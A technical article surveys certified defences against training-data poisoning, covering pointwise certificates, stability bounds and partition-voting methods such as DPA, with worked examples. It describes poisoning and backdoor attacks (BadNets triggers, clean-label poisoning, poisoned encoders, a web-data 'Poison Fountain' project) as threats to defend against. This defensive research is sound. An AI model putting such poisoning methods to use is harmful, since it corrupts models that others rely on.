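# Certified robustness to training-data poisoning through stability and partition aggregation

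## What a poisoning certificate promises

In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker inserts, deletes or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A poisoning certificate is a mathematical proof that no such attack on up to a stated number of examples can change the model's prediction on a particular input. Researchers have published these certificates since about 2020, mostly for image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. Most of the proofs rely on training methods that limit the influence of each example, so that a few bad examples have little effect.

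Gmail's spam filter has faced this threat. The filter learns partly from users who report messages as spam or not spam. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), written from inside Google's anti-abuse work, describes how groups of spammers reported spam in bulk as "not spam", hoping to shift the filter's boundary in their favour. They needed only email accounts and the report button, and did not have to break into any system. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

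### Forms of poisoning

The spammers used false labels. A pure label-flipping attack changes only the labels. Other attackers insert examples, remove existing ones, or alter the content of examples while the labels still look right. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this last kind clean-label poisoning and gives malware detection as its natural setting, because anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus engines assign the label. "General poisoning" usually means any mix of these changes.

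Attacks also differ in aim. An availability attack degrades the model on all inputs, and a targeted attack changes its prediction on one input or a few. A backdoor attack makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose. BadNets (2017), the first backdoor attack that NIST describes, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to one target class. The model learned to assign that class to any image with the patch.

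Routine monitoring catches availability attacks fairly easily because they lower accuracy, but it misses targeted and backdoor attacks. *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for cleaning poisoned datasets, points out that a targeted attack affects too few inputs to change average accuracy, and that clean test data never contain a backdoor's trigger. A defender worried about these attacks therefore wants assurance about individual predictions.

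Tests against known attacks cannot supply it. A defence that stops every attack tried so far may fail against the next one, and Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, note that strong attacks designed around a particular defence have often broken it. A certificate gets round the problem by ignoring what the attacker does and bounding only how much. It covers every possible content for the changed examples, whether the attacker wants a trigger or not. (An attacker who also places the trigger in the test input has an extra power, which calls for a stronger kind of certificate.)

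### Certified radius and certified accuracy

Write f(D, x) for the label that input x receives after training on dataset D. The function f includes the whole training procedure, so D is an input to it just as x is. A pointwise certificate of size r for x is a proof that

f(D′, x) = f(D, x) for every dataset D′ that differs from D by at most r changes.

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) introduced the word "pointwise" for such guarantees and gave the first one against label flips. The certified radius of x is the largest r for which the proof holds. It is a lower bound on the number of changes an attacker needs, so a better proof may raise the radius without changing the model.

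Each input has its own radius, so papers summarise a whole test set with a curve. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly when nobody has poisoned the data. Certified accuracy at r is the share that the model classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least r. Here is an invented curve for a test set of 200 images, with insertions as the only changes:

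| Attack size r | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 80% | 76% | 64% | 50% | 22% | 0% |

At r = 0, the curve shows the clean accuracy, with 160 images classified correctly. At r = 10, it is at 50%, so for 100 images the prediction is correct and no set of ten insertions can change it. The drop from 64% at r = 5 to 50% at r = 10 comes from 28 correctly classified images with radii between five and nine. Another 32 images are classified correctly but have radii below five. Ten insertions may or may not flip them, since the proof does not cover that many. The 40 misclassified images never count, however large their radii. The zero at r = 30 means only that the method proves nothing there, not that an attack of that size would succeed.

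A common summary of the curve is the attack size at which it falls to 50%, here ten. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) report results this way for DPA, a method that takes a vote among models trained on disjoint parts of the data.

The curve is also pessimistic because it allows the attacker a different attack for every test input. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, give an example with two test inputs where the attacker can flip either prediction but not both. Neither input has a certificate, so certified accuracy is 0%, yet no single attack can push the actual accuracy below 50%. They measured the gap on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, for DPA with 50 parts and an attack of size one. Certified accuracy counted input by input was 67.85%, and the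 guaranteed accuracy under any single attack was 68.79%. Wang and colleagues use "certified accuracy" for the second quantity and call the first "certified fraction".

### Guarantees about the average

Older work uses the term "certified defence" for a different guarantee. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) bounds the worst test loss, meaning the average penalty for errors on new data, that an attacker can cause by adding poisoned points amounting to a fraction ε of the clean data. The bound applies to a defender who discards outliers and then fits a classifier to the rest.

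The argument has three steps. The first replaces the test loss with the average loss on the clean training data, which is reasonable if the dataset is large and the model does not overfit. The second adds the loss on the poisoned points, which can only raise the total because loss is never negative. The third assumes that the defender keeps all the clean points, which changes little if the outlier filter is not too aggressive. The defender minimises the resulting quantity and the attacker maximises it, and an efficient algorithm can bound it. The first and third steps are approximations, so the certificate holds only to the extent that they are accurate.

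The results varied by dataset. With 30% poisoned data added, the bounds on test error were 7% for telling handwritten ones from sevens and 10% for telling dogs from fish. These bounds assumed an idealised defender who knows the true centre of each class. When the defender had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, an attack drove the error on ones and sevens to 40%. On film reviews, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23% even against the idealised defender.

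If the 7% bound holds, it still allows 140 errors on 2,000 test images, and it does not prevent the attacker from choosing which 140. Someone who wants one particular email delivered, or one particular loan refused, may need only one error. The robust statistics methods that Rosenfeld and colleagues review have the same limitation. They recover a close approximation to the model that clean data would have produced, or bound its expected loss, usually under assumptions about how the data arise, but they do not guarantee the prediction for any individual input.

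Pointwise certificates do imply a bound on accuracy, at least on a fixed test set. If half the test inputs are classified correctly and have certificates at r = 10, no attack of size ten can push accuracy on that set below half. A pointwise certificate is a stronger guarantee than such a bound, and it needs no assumption about where the data came from.

### Two ways of counting changes

The meaning of a radius of ten depends on what counts as a change, and the literature has two conventions. Let a be the number of original examples missing from the poisoned dataset, and b the number of examples in the poisoned dataset that were not in the original.

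Levine and Feizi use the symmetric difference, a + b, which counts each insertion or deletion as one. An altered example counts as two, because the old version is deleted and the new one is inserted. A flipped label also counts as two, unless the certificate covers only label flips, in which case the usual count is the number of flipped labels.

Jia and colleagues set the other convention in their work on bagging, which takes a vote among models trained on random subsamples. They subtract the number of examples the two datasets share from the size of the larger dataset, which gives the larger of a and b. Under this convention, an altered example counts as one change.

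Suppose an attacker alters three of 100 training examples and inserts two new ones. Each alteration counts as one removal and one insertion, so a is 3 and b is 5. The attack has size 8 under the first convention and 5 under the second.

A radius under either count gives a lower bound on the radius under the other. A radius of R under the symmetric difference guarantees at least R/2, rounded down, under the bagging count. A radius under the bagging count also holds under the symmetric difference, though it understates the protection against alterations. The two counts agree for attacks that only insert examples or only delete them. A symmetric-difference radius of nine therefore covers nine inserted images but only four altered ones, and comparing methods without converting their radii can introduce an error of a factor of two.

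A few certificates measure the size of an attack without counting examples. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) uses the total change in pixel values across all training images. A limit on this total cannot be converted at a fixed rate into a number of freely rewritten examples.

### Unchanged, which is not the same as correct

A pointwise certificate proves that the prediction stays the same, but the prediction may still be wrong. As Rosenfeld (2020) writes in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways". For example, a classifier that labels every email "not spam" has an unlimited radius on every input but is useless. Certified accuracy therefore counts only correct predictions, so it can be computed only on test sets with known labels. In use,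 the defender sees a prediction and a radius, and has to judge from past accuracy how far to trust the prediction.

For some decisions, the important thing is that poisoning cannot change the prediction. Rosenfeld mentions loans and parole, where people want to know that nobody tampered with the training data to force a particular outcome.

### A proof computed on suspect data

The definition above considers r changes to a dataset D. The defender computes the radius from the data they received, which may already be poisoned, so D may not be the clean data. How can a radius computed on poisoned data be used to learn anything about the clean data?

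A defender can compute a certificate without seeing the clean dataset because distance between datasets is symmetric. If an attacker turned the clean dataset C into the received dataset P with r changes, then r changes also turn P back into C. A deletion undoes each insertion, an insertion undoes each deletion, and restoring the original undoes each alteration. This holds under both ways of counting. If the defender computes a radius R from P, every dataset within R changes of P gives the same prediction on x. If the attacker made at most R changes, C is one of those datasets, so f(C, x) = f(P, x).

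The argument needs a theorem that holds for any starting dataset, clean or not. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) stress in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that certificates from votes over disjoint parts of the data have this property. The bound of Steinhardt and colleagues does not, because their algorithm takes the clean dataset as input. Their bound is useful for assessing a defence in advance on trusted data.

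An attack can shrink the radius the defender computes even when it does not change the prediction. Suppose an input has radius ten on the clean data and the attacker makes seven changes. The prediction stays the same, but under a voting method those changes may have narrowed the vote so much that the defender computes a radius of only three from the received data and can no longer prove that seven changes did no harm. Researchers usually compute published curves on clean benchmark data, so the curves show which predictions an attack would leave unchanged, but not which certificates the defender could still issue afterwards.

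A certificate also does not rule out an attack larger than its radius. An attacker who has changed 500 examples may have caused a wrong prediction with a radius as large as 50. The certificate is still true, since no 50 further changes would alter the prediction, but it does not cover the clean data, which are 500 changes away. The radius does not measure how many examples the attacker changed, so the defender needs some other reason to believe that the number is small, such as a limit on how many examples each user can contribute.

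### Data outside the defended stage

The certificate covers changes to D, the data that the proof treats as training data. Many developers now start with a pretrained encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of useful features, and train a small classifier on top of it with a modest set of labelled examples. The certificate usually covers only the data used to train the classifier.

*Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2022) applied bagging to STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled training images. With networks trained from scratch, clean accuracy was 55.9% and the average certified radius of the correctly classified images was 2.8, counting each altered example once. With a pretrained encoder from OpenAI held fixed and only the last layer trained, accuracy rose to 97.9% and the average radius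 to 68.8.

The 68.8 changes are to the 5,000 labelled images. The certificate doesn't cover the 400 million pairs of images and texts from the public internet that the encoder had learned from. Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that no adversary interfered with the pretraining, and they leave the encoder's security out of scope.

That assumption may not hold, since poisoned encoders are a practical possibility. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) develops a defence for the case where backdoors are in the encoder as well as in the labelled data. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports on a project that tries to poison web data by asking website owners to hide links to faulty code where AI companies' crawlers will collect it. It is unknown whether this has damaged any model, but the project targets the kind of data that the certificates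 assume is clean.

Label-flipping certificates can avoid the problem. The attacker can change only labels, so the defender can safely learn features from the training inputs without their labels, as Rosenfeld and colleagues point out. This option is not available against general poisoning, where the attacker can also change the inputs. The voting methods cannot cover a shared pretrained encoder simply by counting its pretraining data as part of D. Their proofs rely on each example affecting only a few voters, and a single poisoned example could affect every vote through the shared encoder.

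## How a stable learning algorithm yields a fixed prediction

Most classifiers compute a score for each class and predict the class with the highest score. Suppose that changing one training example moves every class score on an input x by at most b. After one change, the winning class has lost at most b and any rival has gained at most b, so the winner's lead has shrunk by at most 2b. After r changes it has shrunk by at most 2br. The prediction therefore stays the same for every

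r < lead / (2b).

Many pointwise certificates against poisoning are versions of this inequality that differ in their score and in how they establish b. The defender can compute the lead from the trained model, but b is harder to establish because it has to cover every example an attacker could invent.

### Votes and log-probabilities

In DPA, the method of Levine and Feizi, the score of a class is the number of votes it gets from the separately trained base models. Inserting or deleting one example changes the training data of only one base model, so at most one vote changes and no class's count changes by more than one, which gives b = 1. If 31 of 50 base models vote "truck", 12 vote "ship" and the other seven vote for other classes, the lead is 19, and the prediction stays the same after any nine insertions or deletions. Ten could change the vote to 21 for "truck" and 22 for "ship".

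A differentially private training algorithm adds randomness, so the label that x receives is random, and the defender can predict the most probable label. Each label's score is the natural logarithm of its probability. In the pure form of the guarantee (δ = 0), changing one training example multiplies or divides the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so each score moves by at most ε, and b = ε. If ε = 0.1 and the top two labels have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, the lead is ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.89, and the prediction holds for up to 14 changes.

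Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used the same reasoning to bound an attacker's expected cost, a number that is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants. They go from the clean dataset to the poisoned one by changing one item at a time, and apply the privacy guarantee to each change. To cut a positive cost by a factor τ, the attacker must change at least (ln τ)/ε items. At ε = 0.1, halving the cost takes at least seven changes, where altering an item counts as one change.

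### A radius from regularisation

A single model trained in the ordinary way can also have a known b if the training problem is simple enough. The tool comes from research on generalisation, the question of how well a model's performance on its training data carries over to new data. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, call a learning algorithm uniformly stable with constant β if removing any one example from any training set changes the loss on any labelled input by at most β. Write A(D) for the model trained on D and ℓ for the loss. The definition then requires

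|ℓ(A(D), z) − ℓ(A(D without zᵢ), z)| ≤ β for every dataset D, every i and every labelled input z.

Replacing an example changes the loss by at most 2β, since a replacement is a removal followed by an insertion.

The definition is useless if the loss only counts errors. A predicted label is either right or wrong, so β can only be 0 or 1, and 0 would mean the algorithm learns the same classifier from all data. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore use the real-valued score behind the label, which can change slightly without changing sign.

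The main examples are regularised learning algorithms. In the linear case, the algorithm chooses the weight vector w that minimises the average training loss plus λ‖w‖², a penalty on large weights. An input's score is the inner product of w with the input's feature vector. The loss must be a convex function of the score and change by at most σ per unit change in the score. Each feature vector must have length at most κ.

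The bound takes a few lines to derive. Let w be the weights learned from all N examples and w′ the weights learned without example i. The convexity of the loss and the quadratic penalty together imply

2‖w − w′‖² ≤ (σ/λN) × (change in the score of example i).

The feature vector of example i has length at most κ, so its score changes by at most κ‖w − w′‖. Substituting this and dividing by 2‖w − w′‖ gives ‖w − w′‖ ≤ σκ/(2λN). Any other input also has a feature vector of length at most κ, so its score changes by at most

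b = σκ²/(2λN).

The loss can change σ times as fast as the score, which gives β = σ²κ²/(2λN) for uniform stability. For a support vector machine, a standard two-class method, σ is 1. (The result covers the version without a constant offset in the score.)

A two-class method has a single score h(x), and its sign gives the label. Taking h(x) and −h(x) as the scores of the two classes makes the lead 2|h(x)|, so the prediction holds for every r < |h(x)|/b. Suppose there are 50,000 training examples and the defender shortens every feature vector to length at most 1. An input with a score of 1 then has these radii:

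| λ | b | Certified radius (insertions or deletions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 999 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.000001 | 10 | 0 |

An altered example counts as two changes here.

The table overstates the benefit of a heavy penalty, because a large λ also shrinks the scores. An input that scores 1 at λ = 0.0001 might score only 0.05 at λ = 0.01, where its radius would be 49. A heavy penalty can also reduce accuracy. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that an algorithm that simply minimises its training error is not stable in their sense, and that a stable one must make a significant number of training errors.

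The proof of the bound keeps the factor 1/N after removing an example, which amounts to holding λN fixed. To use the bound against an attacker who can insert or delete examples, a defender should therefore set λN in advance and not recompute it when the dataset's size changes. The defender must also scale down each feature vector independently, because dividing them all by the length of the longest would let one inserted example change the whole dataset.

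### Why deep networks fall outside the bound

The derivation assumes that the loss is convex in the weights and that training finds the exact minimum. Neither holds for deep networks, whose training usually stops at a point that depends on the random starting weights and the order of the data. These networks also learn their features from the training set, so a poisoned example can change the feature vectors, which the derivation treats as fixed. A regularised linear classifier on a frozen encoder meets the assumptions, as long as the attacker cannot alter the encoder.

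Researchers have also derived stability bounds for stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method that trains most networks. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) revisit a 2016 result for convex, smooth losses whose gradients have length at most L. If the steps are small enough, replacing one example changes the loss by at most 2L² times the total size of the steps that used that example. Such steps never move two weight vectors further apart, so the training runs with and without the replacement can separate only at steps where their examples differ. On a non-convex loss, any step can widen the gap, and it can become enormous over many steps. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker observe that even for small networks, the resulting constants are too large to give a meaningful bound.

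*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) avoids the need for such a constant by computing a region that contains every set of weights that training could reach from any permitted version of the dataset. It then bounds each class's score over that region. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no permitted change to the dataset can alter the prediction. The method does not require convexity, but it cannot certify a prediction when the region is so large that the predicted class's score range overlaps another's.

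### Every dataset on the attacker's path

The inequality at the start of this section adds up r steps, as the attacker moves from D to D₁, from D₁ to D₂ and so on. Each step starts from a different dataset, and b must bound the change at every step. Testing the effect of single changes to the dataset the defender holds is therefore not enough.

For example, if values must lie between 0 and 1, a dataset of five zeros and two ones has a median of 0. Any single replacement leaves at least four zeros, so the median stays 0, but changing two zeros to ones moves it to 1, the largest change possible. A defender who measured sensitivity only at this dataset would find b = 0 and wrongly conclude that no number of replacements matters.

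*Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2011; conference version 2007) distinguishes local from global sensitivity. Local sensitivity is the most that one change to a given dataset can alter the output, and global sensitivity is the maximum of this over all datasets. The median above has local sensitivity 0 and global sensitivity 1. The global sensitivity always works as b in the inequality. A smaller b also works if it bounds the local sensitivity at every dataset within r − 1 changes of the received one, because each of the first r steps of any attack starts from one of those datasets.

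In *Differentially Private Feature Selection via Stability Arguments*, Smith and Thakurta (2013) call this kind of safety margin the distance to instability. They define a function as stable on a dataset if adding or removing any one element leaves its value unchanged. The distance to instability is the number of elements one must add or remove to reach a dataset where the function is not stable. Suppose the function is the label predicted for x. If the distance is seven, no seven insertions or deletions can change the label, but some set of eight can. The distance to instability is therefore the largest radius that any valid certificate could give.

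Smith and Thakurta wanted to publish the result of an analysis without revealing whether any particular person was in the data. Stating that the result is stable could leak information, because a dataset may be stable while its neighbour is not. The distance to instability changes by at most one between neighbours, so their algorithm adds random noise to the distance and releases the result only if the noisy distance is large enough. The noise is there to protect privacy, so a defender against poisoning does not need it.

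In both uses, finding the exact distance may require searching all nearby datasets. Smith and Thakurta replace the distance with a lower bound that is easy to compute and also changes by at most one per changed example. The quantity lead/(2b) has both properties, since changing one example changes the lead by at most 2b.

A stability score based on conditions checked only on the current dataset can change sharply when one training example is replaced. *Learning Sparse Support under Differential Privacy* (2026) builds a stability score for the lasso, a regression method that selects a few relevant variables. Replacing one example could make one of the score's requirements fail and drop the score straight to zero, so the method includes a buffer that makes the score fall gradually.

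### Voting before poisoning certificates

For many learning algorithms, nobody knows a useful lower bound on the distance to instability. Nissim and colleagues had already avoided this problem with their "sample and aggregate" framework, also called subsample-and-aggregate. It runs the original algorithm on several small random samples of the data and combines the results with a rule whose output a few outlying results cannot change much. The algorithm can be a black box, because the guarantee comes from the combining rule and from each example appearing in only a few samples.

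Smith and Thakurta applied the idea to algorithms with a finite set of possible outputs. They run the algorithm on many random subsamples and return the most frequent output. Their lower bound on the distance to instability is, up to a scaling factor, the gap in frequency between the two most frequent outputs. This is a vote gap, and the first poisoning certificates based on votes appeared seven years later.

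The analysis is even simpler when the subsets are disjoint. *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (2020) describes a version for classifiers in which changing one training example can change the prediction of at most one classifier. *PAC learning with stable and private predictions* (2019) notes that averaging models trained on k disjoint subsets improves stability by a factor of k but requires k times as much data.

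The algorithm in *Model-Agnostic Private Learning via Stability* (Bassily, Thakkar and Thakurta, 2018) is very close to partition voting as a defence. It splits the data into k non-overlapping chunks, trains a classifier on each and takes the most common label. It uses the vote gap minus one as the distance to instability. A poisoning certificate has to be stricter, because one changed chunk can move a vote from the winner to the runner-up. For example, two changed chunks can turn a 3 to 0 vote, which has a gap of three, into 1 to 2. The inequality with b = 1 accounts for this by dividing the gap by two.

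To protect the privacy of the training examples, Bassily and colleagues added noise to the distance and withheld unstable answers. DPA adds no noise and uses the margin itself as a guarantee against an attacker.

### Average stability and chosen examples

Much of the research on stability concerns a weaker property, in which the change to the data is random. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2024) proves this property for a form of bagging that averages the base models' outputs instead of counting votes. The outputs must lie between 0 and 1, but the base algorithm can be arbitrarily unstable. The theorem holds for every dataset and test input.

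Let p = s/N be the share of the data in each subsample, drawn without replacement. The theorem concerns the average over all possible subsamples. It guarantees that at most a fraction q of the examples can move the prediction by more than t when removed one at a time, provided that

q × t² ≥ p / (4(N − 1)(1 − p)).

With 500 examples and subsamples of 250, the right-hand side is 1/1996. Setting t = 0.1 gives q of about 0.05, so at most 25 of the 500 examples can each move the prediction by more than 0.1. Soloff and colleagues also show that improving the condition by more than a constant factor requires assumptions about the base algorithm.

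The theorem leaves those 25 examples unrestricted, and an attacker would look for such examples. Soloff and colleagues separately prove that removing the most influential example moves the prediction by at most p, because only that share of the subsamples contains it. This bound is tight because a base algorithm can reach it by outputting 1 if the test input is in its training data and 0 otherwise. If the input occurs once in the dataset, removing it lowers the bagged output from p to 0.

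Tightening the average condition helps little here. To rule out even one exceptional example among 500, q must be below 1/500. Then t has to be about 0.5, which is no better than the worst-case bound p = 0.5.

Certificates therefore use b = p. If the winning class has 90% of the votes and the runner-up has 10%, the lead is 0.8. With subsamples of half the data, b is 0.5 and the inequality gives r < 0.8, so the radius is zero. With subsamples of 50 from 50,000 examples, b is 0.001 and the radius is 399 insertions. Smaller subsamples give larger radii for a given lead, but models trained on 50 examples may agree less, which would reduce the lead.

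Average stability is enough for generalisation because generalisation is also measured on average. Bousquet and Elisseeff show that the expected gap between a model's loss on new data and its loss on the training data equals the expected change in loss on a fresh example when the model is retrained with that example in place of a training example. All the examples come from the same distribution, so a rare example with a huge influence contributes little to the average.

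Stability under random changes to the training set does not guarantee robustness to an attacker, who chooses the examples to insert. Consider a classifier that takes the majority label of the 11 nearest training examples, out of 50,000. Each prediction depends on only 11 examples, so removing a random one changes the label with probability at most 11/50,000. Suppose all 11 neighbours of x are labelled "cat". If an attacker inserts six copies of x labelled "dog", they replace six of those neighbours and "dog" wins six to five, although only six of the 50,006 examples are poisoned. Each insertion changes any label's vote count by at most b = 1, so the original lead of 11 votes gives the correct certified radius of five insertions.

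Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, extend the theory of bagging to other kinds of perturbation, including corrupted data. In their corruption example, the corrupted entries are still chosen at random, and their new values come from a fixed distribution. They also note that experiments cannot certify stability when data are limited. So a defender who retrains a model many times with random examples left out, and sees no change, has not proved even average stability.

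A definition of stability suited to poisoning has to let the attacker choose the poisoned dataset. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) defines instability as an average over clean datasets and test inputs, taking the worst poisoned dataset within the attacker's budget for each pair. A learner's error under poisoning is at least the larger of its instability and its ordinary error rate, and at most their sum.

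Bassily and colleagues show that a voting ensemble can turn the average-case stability of a base algorithm into a worst-case guarantee. If models trained on different clean chunks usually agree, the vote gap is wide, which limits what any attacker can do. Suppose that on some input each of 200 models picks the same label with probability 3/4, so that label gets about 150 votes. If it gets exactly 150, it leads every rival by at least 100, and the prediction survives any 49 insertions or deletions.

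## Voting over disjoint parts of the training data

To protect privacy, Bassily and colleagues split a training set into chunks and took a vote. Levine and Feizi arrived at nearly the same design from research on attacks that change a few pixels of a test image. Their earlier defence classified many copies of the image, each with most of its pixels removed, and took a vote. DPA, which they released in 2020 and published at ICLR in 2021, removes training examples instead of pixels. They describe it as the first method to give pointwise certificates against general poisoning.

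### From hash function to vote

The defender first chooses k, the number of parts, and a hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns any training example into a whole number. Levine and Feizi add up an image's pixel values. The image is then assigned to the part given by the remainder when this sum is divided by k. With k = 50, an image whose pixel values add up to 391,217 goes into part 17. The hash should produce numbers much larger than k, so that the remainders spread evenly and the parts have similar sizes.

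The defender then trains one base model on each part. Each base model votes on the class of an input, and the class with the most votes wins. If two classes tie, the one with the lower index in a fixed numbering wins.

Let c be the winning class and n_c its number of votes. The theorem gives the certified radius as

r = ⌊(n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of (n_c′ + [c′ < c])) / 2⌋,

where [c′ < c] is 1 if the rival c′ has a lower index than c and 0 otherwise, and the outer brackets mean rounding down. A rival with a lower index gets the extra vote because it would win a tie. The radius counts insertions and deletions, so an altered example counts as two changes.

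The proof uses the stability argument, with votes as the scores. The hash assigns each inserted or deleted example to exactly one part, and the base models trained on unchanged parts vote as before. So r changes affect at most r votes, and the lead of c over c′ remains at least n_c − n_c′ − 2r. If r is no larger than the radius, this lead is at least 1 over rivals that win ties against c and at least 0 over the others, so c still wins.

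Suppose 11 base models vote 8 to 3 for "cat" over "dog". The gap is five, and the radius is two. If an attacker changes two "cat" votes to "dog", "cat" still wins 6 to 5, but a third change makes "dog" win 6 to 5. Eleven votes for two classes cannot tie, but ten can, and the class with the lower index then wins. If the ten votes split 7 to 3 for "cat", two changes produce a tie, so the radius is two if "cat" has the lower index and one if "dog" does.

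The hash does not have to be secret. An attacker who knows it can pick pixel values that send a poisoned image to any part, but the proof already covers the worst case, in which every change hits a different part and switches its vote to the strongest rival. Adding thousands of images to one part still changes at most one vote. The radius cannot exceed k/2, because switching half the votes is enough to overturn even a unanimous result.

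The theorem makes no assumptions about the base models' architecture or how well they learn, so it applies to deep networks. However, its guarantee is no stronger when a base model would in fact withstand a few poisoned examples. Later work has found voting rules that certify more robustness from the same base models.

### Conditions on the training code

The proof assumes that if the contents of a part do not change, the vote of the base model trained on it does not change either. Ordinary training code violates this assumption in several ways. The defender could still count the votes and compute a radius from them, but the proof would not guarantee that radius.

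The hash must depend only on the example itself. If a defender put the first 1,000 of 50,000 images in part 1, the next 1,000 in part 2, and so on, inserting one image at the front of the file would push the last image of each part into the next. All 50 parts would change, and so could every vote. Any rule that uses the size of the dataset or the positions of its examples carries the same risk.

Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a more general condition in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*. The part an example is assigned to may depend on data the attacker cannot change, but not on any other example the attacker could change. They study graphs, such as papers linked by citations, and assume that the attacker can change links or labels but not the features that describe each paper. They assign each link to a part by applying the MD5 hash function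 to the features of the two papers it connects, so adding or removing a link affects one part, and replacing one link with another affects two.

The order of the examples matters too. A neural network learns from small batches in sequence, so the same images in a different order usually give different weights. An attacker could therefore change every base model just by shuffling the file, without inserting or deleting any examples. To prevent this, Levine and Feizi sort each part by pixel values before training on it, so the trained model depends only on which examples the part contains.

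Training also uses random numbers, for instance to set the starting weights and crop the images. If these differed between runs, a base model could change its vote without any change to its data. In the 8 to 3 example, two poisoned votes and one such random change would flip the result, even though the attack was within the radius. The defender therefore has to fix the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random sequence, and must not derive it from anything the attacker can influence.

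Levine and Feizi use each part's number as its seed. Using the same seed for all parts would also satisfy the proof, but it makes the base models' mistakes more alike. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, they compared the two choices using 3,000 base models trained with their label-flipping method (described below). The vote was right on 91.60% of test images with a shared seed and 93.90% with separate seeds, although the individual base models were slightly more accurate with the shared one.

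A fixed seed is not enough if the calculations vary. Some graphics processors add the same numbers in a different order from run to run, which changes the rounding errors, and training can amplify the difference. The defender has to run the software in a mode that repeats every calculation exactly.

Finally, the base models must not share anything computed from the whole training set. Levine and Feizi found that the published code they started from rescaled images using statistics of the full dataset, even when it trained a network on a small subset. One inserted image would therefore have affected every base model. They fixed this by computing the statistics separately for each part. Tuning the learning rate on the full dataset would create a similar problem.

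### Results against insertions and deletions

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images), and GTSRB, a German traffic-sign benchmark with 39,209 training images in 43 classes. The median radius below is the attack size at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

| Dataset | k | Average examples per part | Accuracy of one base model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
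|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

These results were the starting point for later methods. The best medians are 509 changes on MNIST (about 0.85% of the training set), nine on CIFAR-10 (about 0.02%) and 20 on GTSRB (about 0.05%). These medians are roughly half as large against altered images.

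The method does so well on MNIST because a network can learn something about digits from very few examples. With 3,000 parts, each base model sees about two images of each digit and is wrong half the time, but the wrong votes are spread over nine other digits, so the right digit usually wins by a wide margin. On CIFAR-10, base models trained on 50 images each reach only 23.20% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. Raising the number of parts, k, from 50 to 250 cuts the median radius from nine to five. At 1,000 parts there is no median because the vote classifies fewer than half of the test images correctly. The number of parts is therefore limited by how much data each base model needs.

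Preprocessing can make up for some of the missing data. Traffic-sign photographs vary widely in lighting, and a small part may contain no dark examples of a given sign. Levine and Feizi tried histogram equalization, which evens out the brightness within each image. With 50 parts, it raised the accuracy of a GTSRB base model from 73.94% to 80.98% and the median radius from 20 to 23. The proof still holds because the method processes each image separately.

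Training took modest compute on these small datasets. With CIFAR-10 split into 50 parts, each base model took about a minute and a half to train on one graphics processor, or about 75 minutes for all 50. The 3,000 MNIST models took about 13.5 hours in total, though a defender can train them in parallel. Every prediction also requires running all k models.

### When the attacker can change only labels

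The second method in the same paper, semi-supervised DPA (SS-DPA), certifies more changes but covers only label flips. It divides only the labels into parts and trains every base model on all the images without their labels, which is safe because this attacker cannot change the images. Each base model therefore learns from many examples but few labels, a standard problem called semi-supervised learning.

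Levine and Feizi first train a network to turn images into features, using all the images but no labels. For MNIST they use RotNet, which learns to tell how far an image has been rotated. For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB they use SimCLR, which learns to recognise two altered copies of the same picture as a pair. The defender trains this network only once. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, each base model is then a linear classifier trained on those features and the labels in its own part.

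When the images are clean, the defender can also split them more evenly, by sorting them by pixel values and dealing them out in turn to the k parts. This would be unsafe in DPA, where one inserted image could shift the positions of all those after it, but flipping a label doesn't move any images. Equal parts help because a model with too few examples loses more accuracy than a model with extra examples gains. On MNIST with 3,000 parts, the even split raised the median radius from 606 to 645 label flips. It made little difference on the other two datasets.

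The theorem has the same formula as before, but r is now the number of flipped labels. It assumes that no image appears twice with different labels, which was true of all three datasets.

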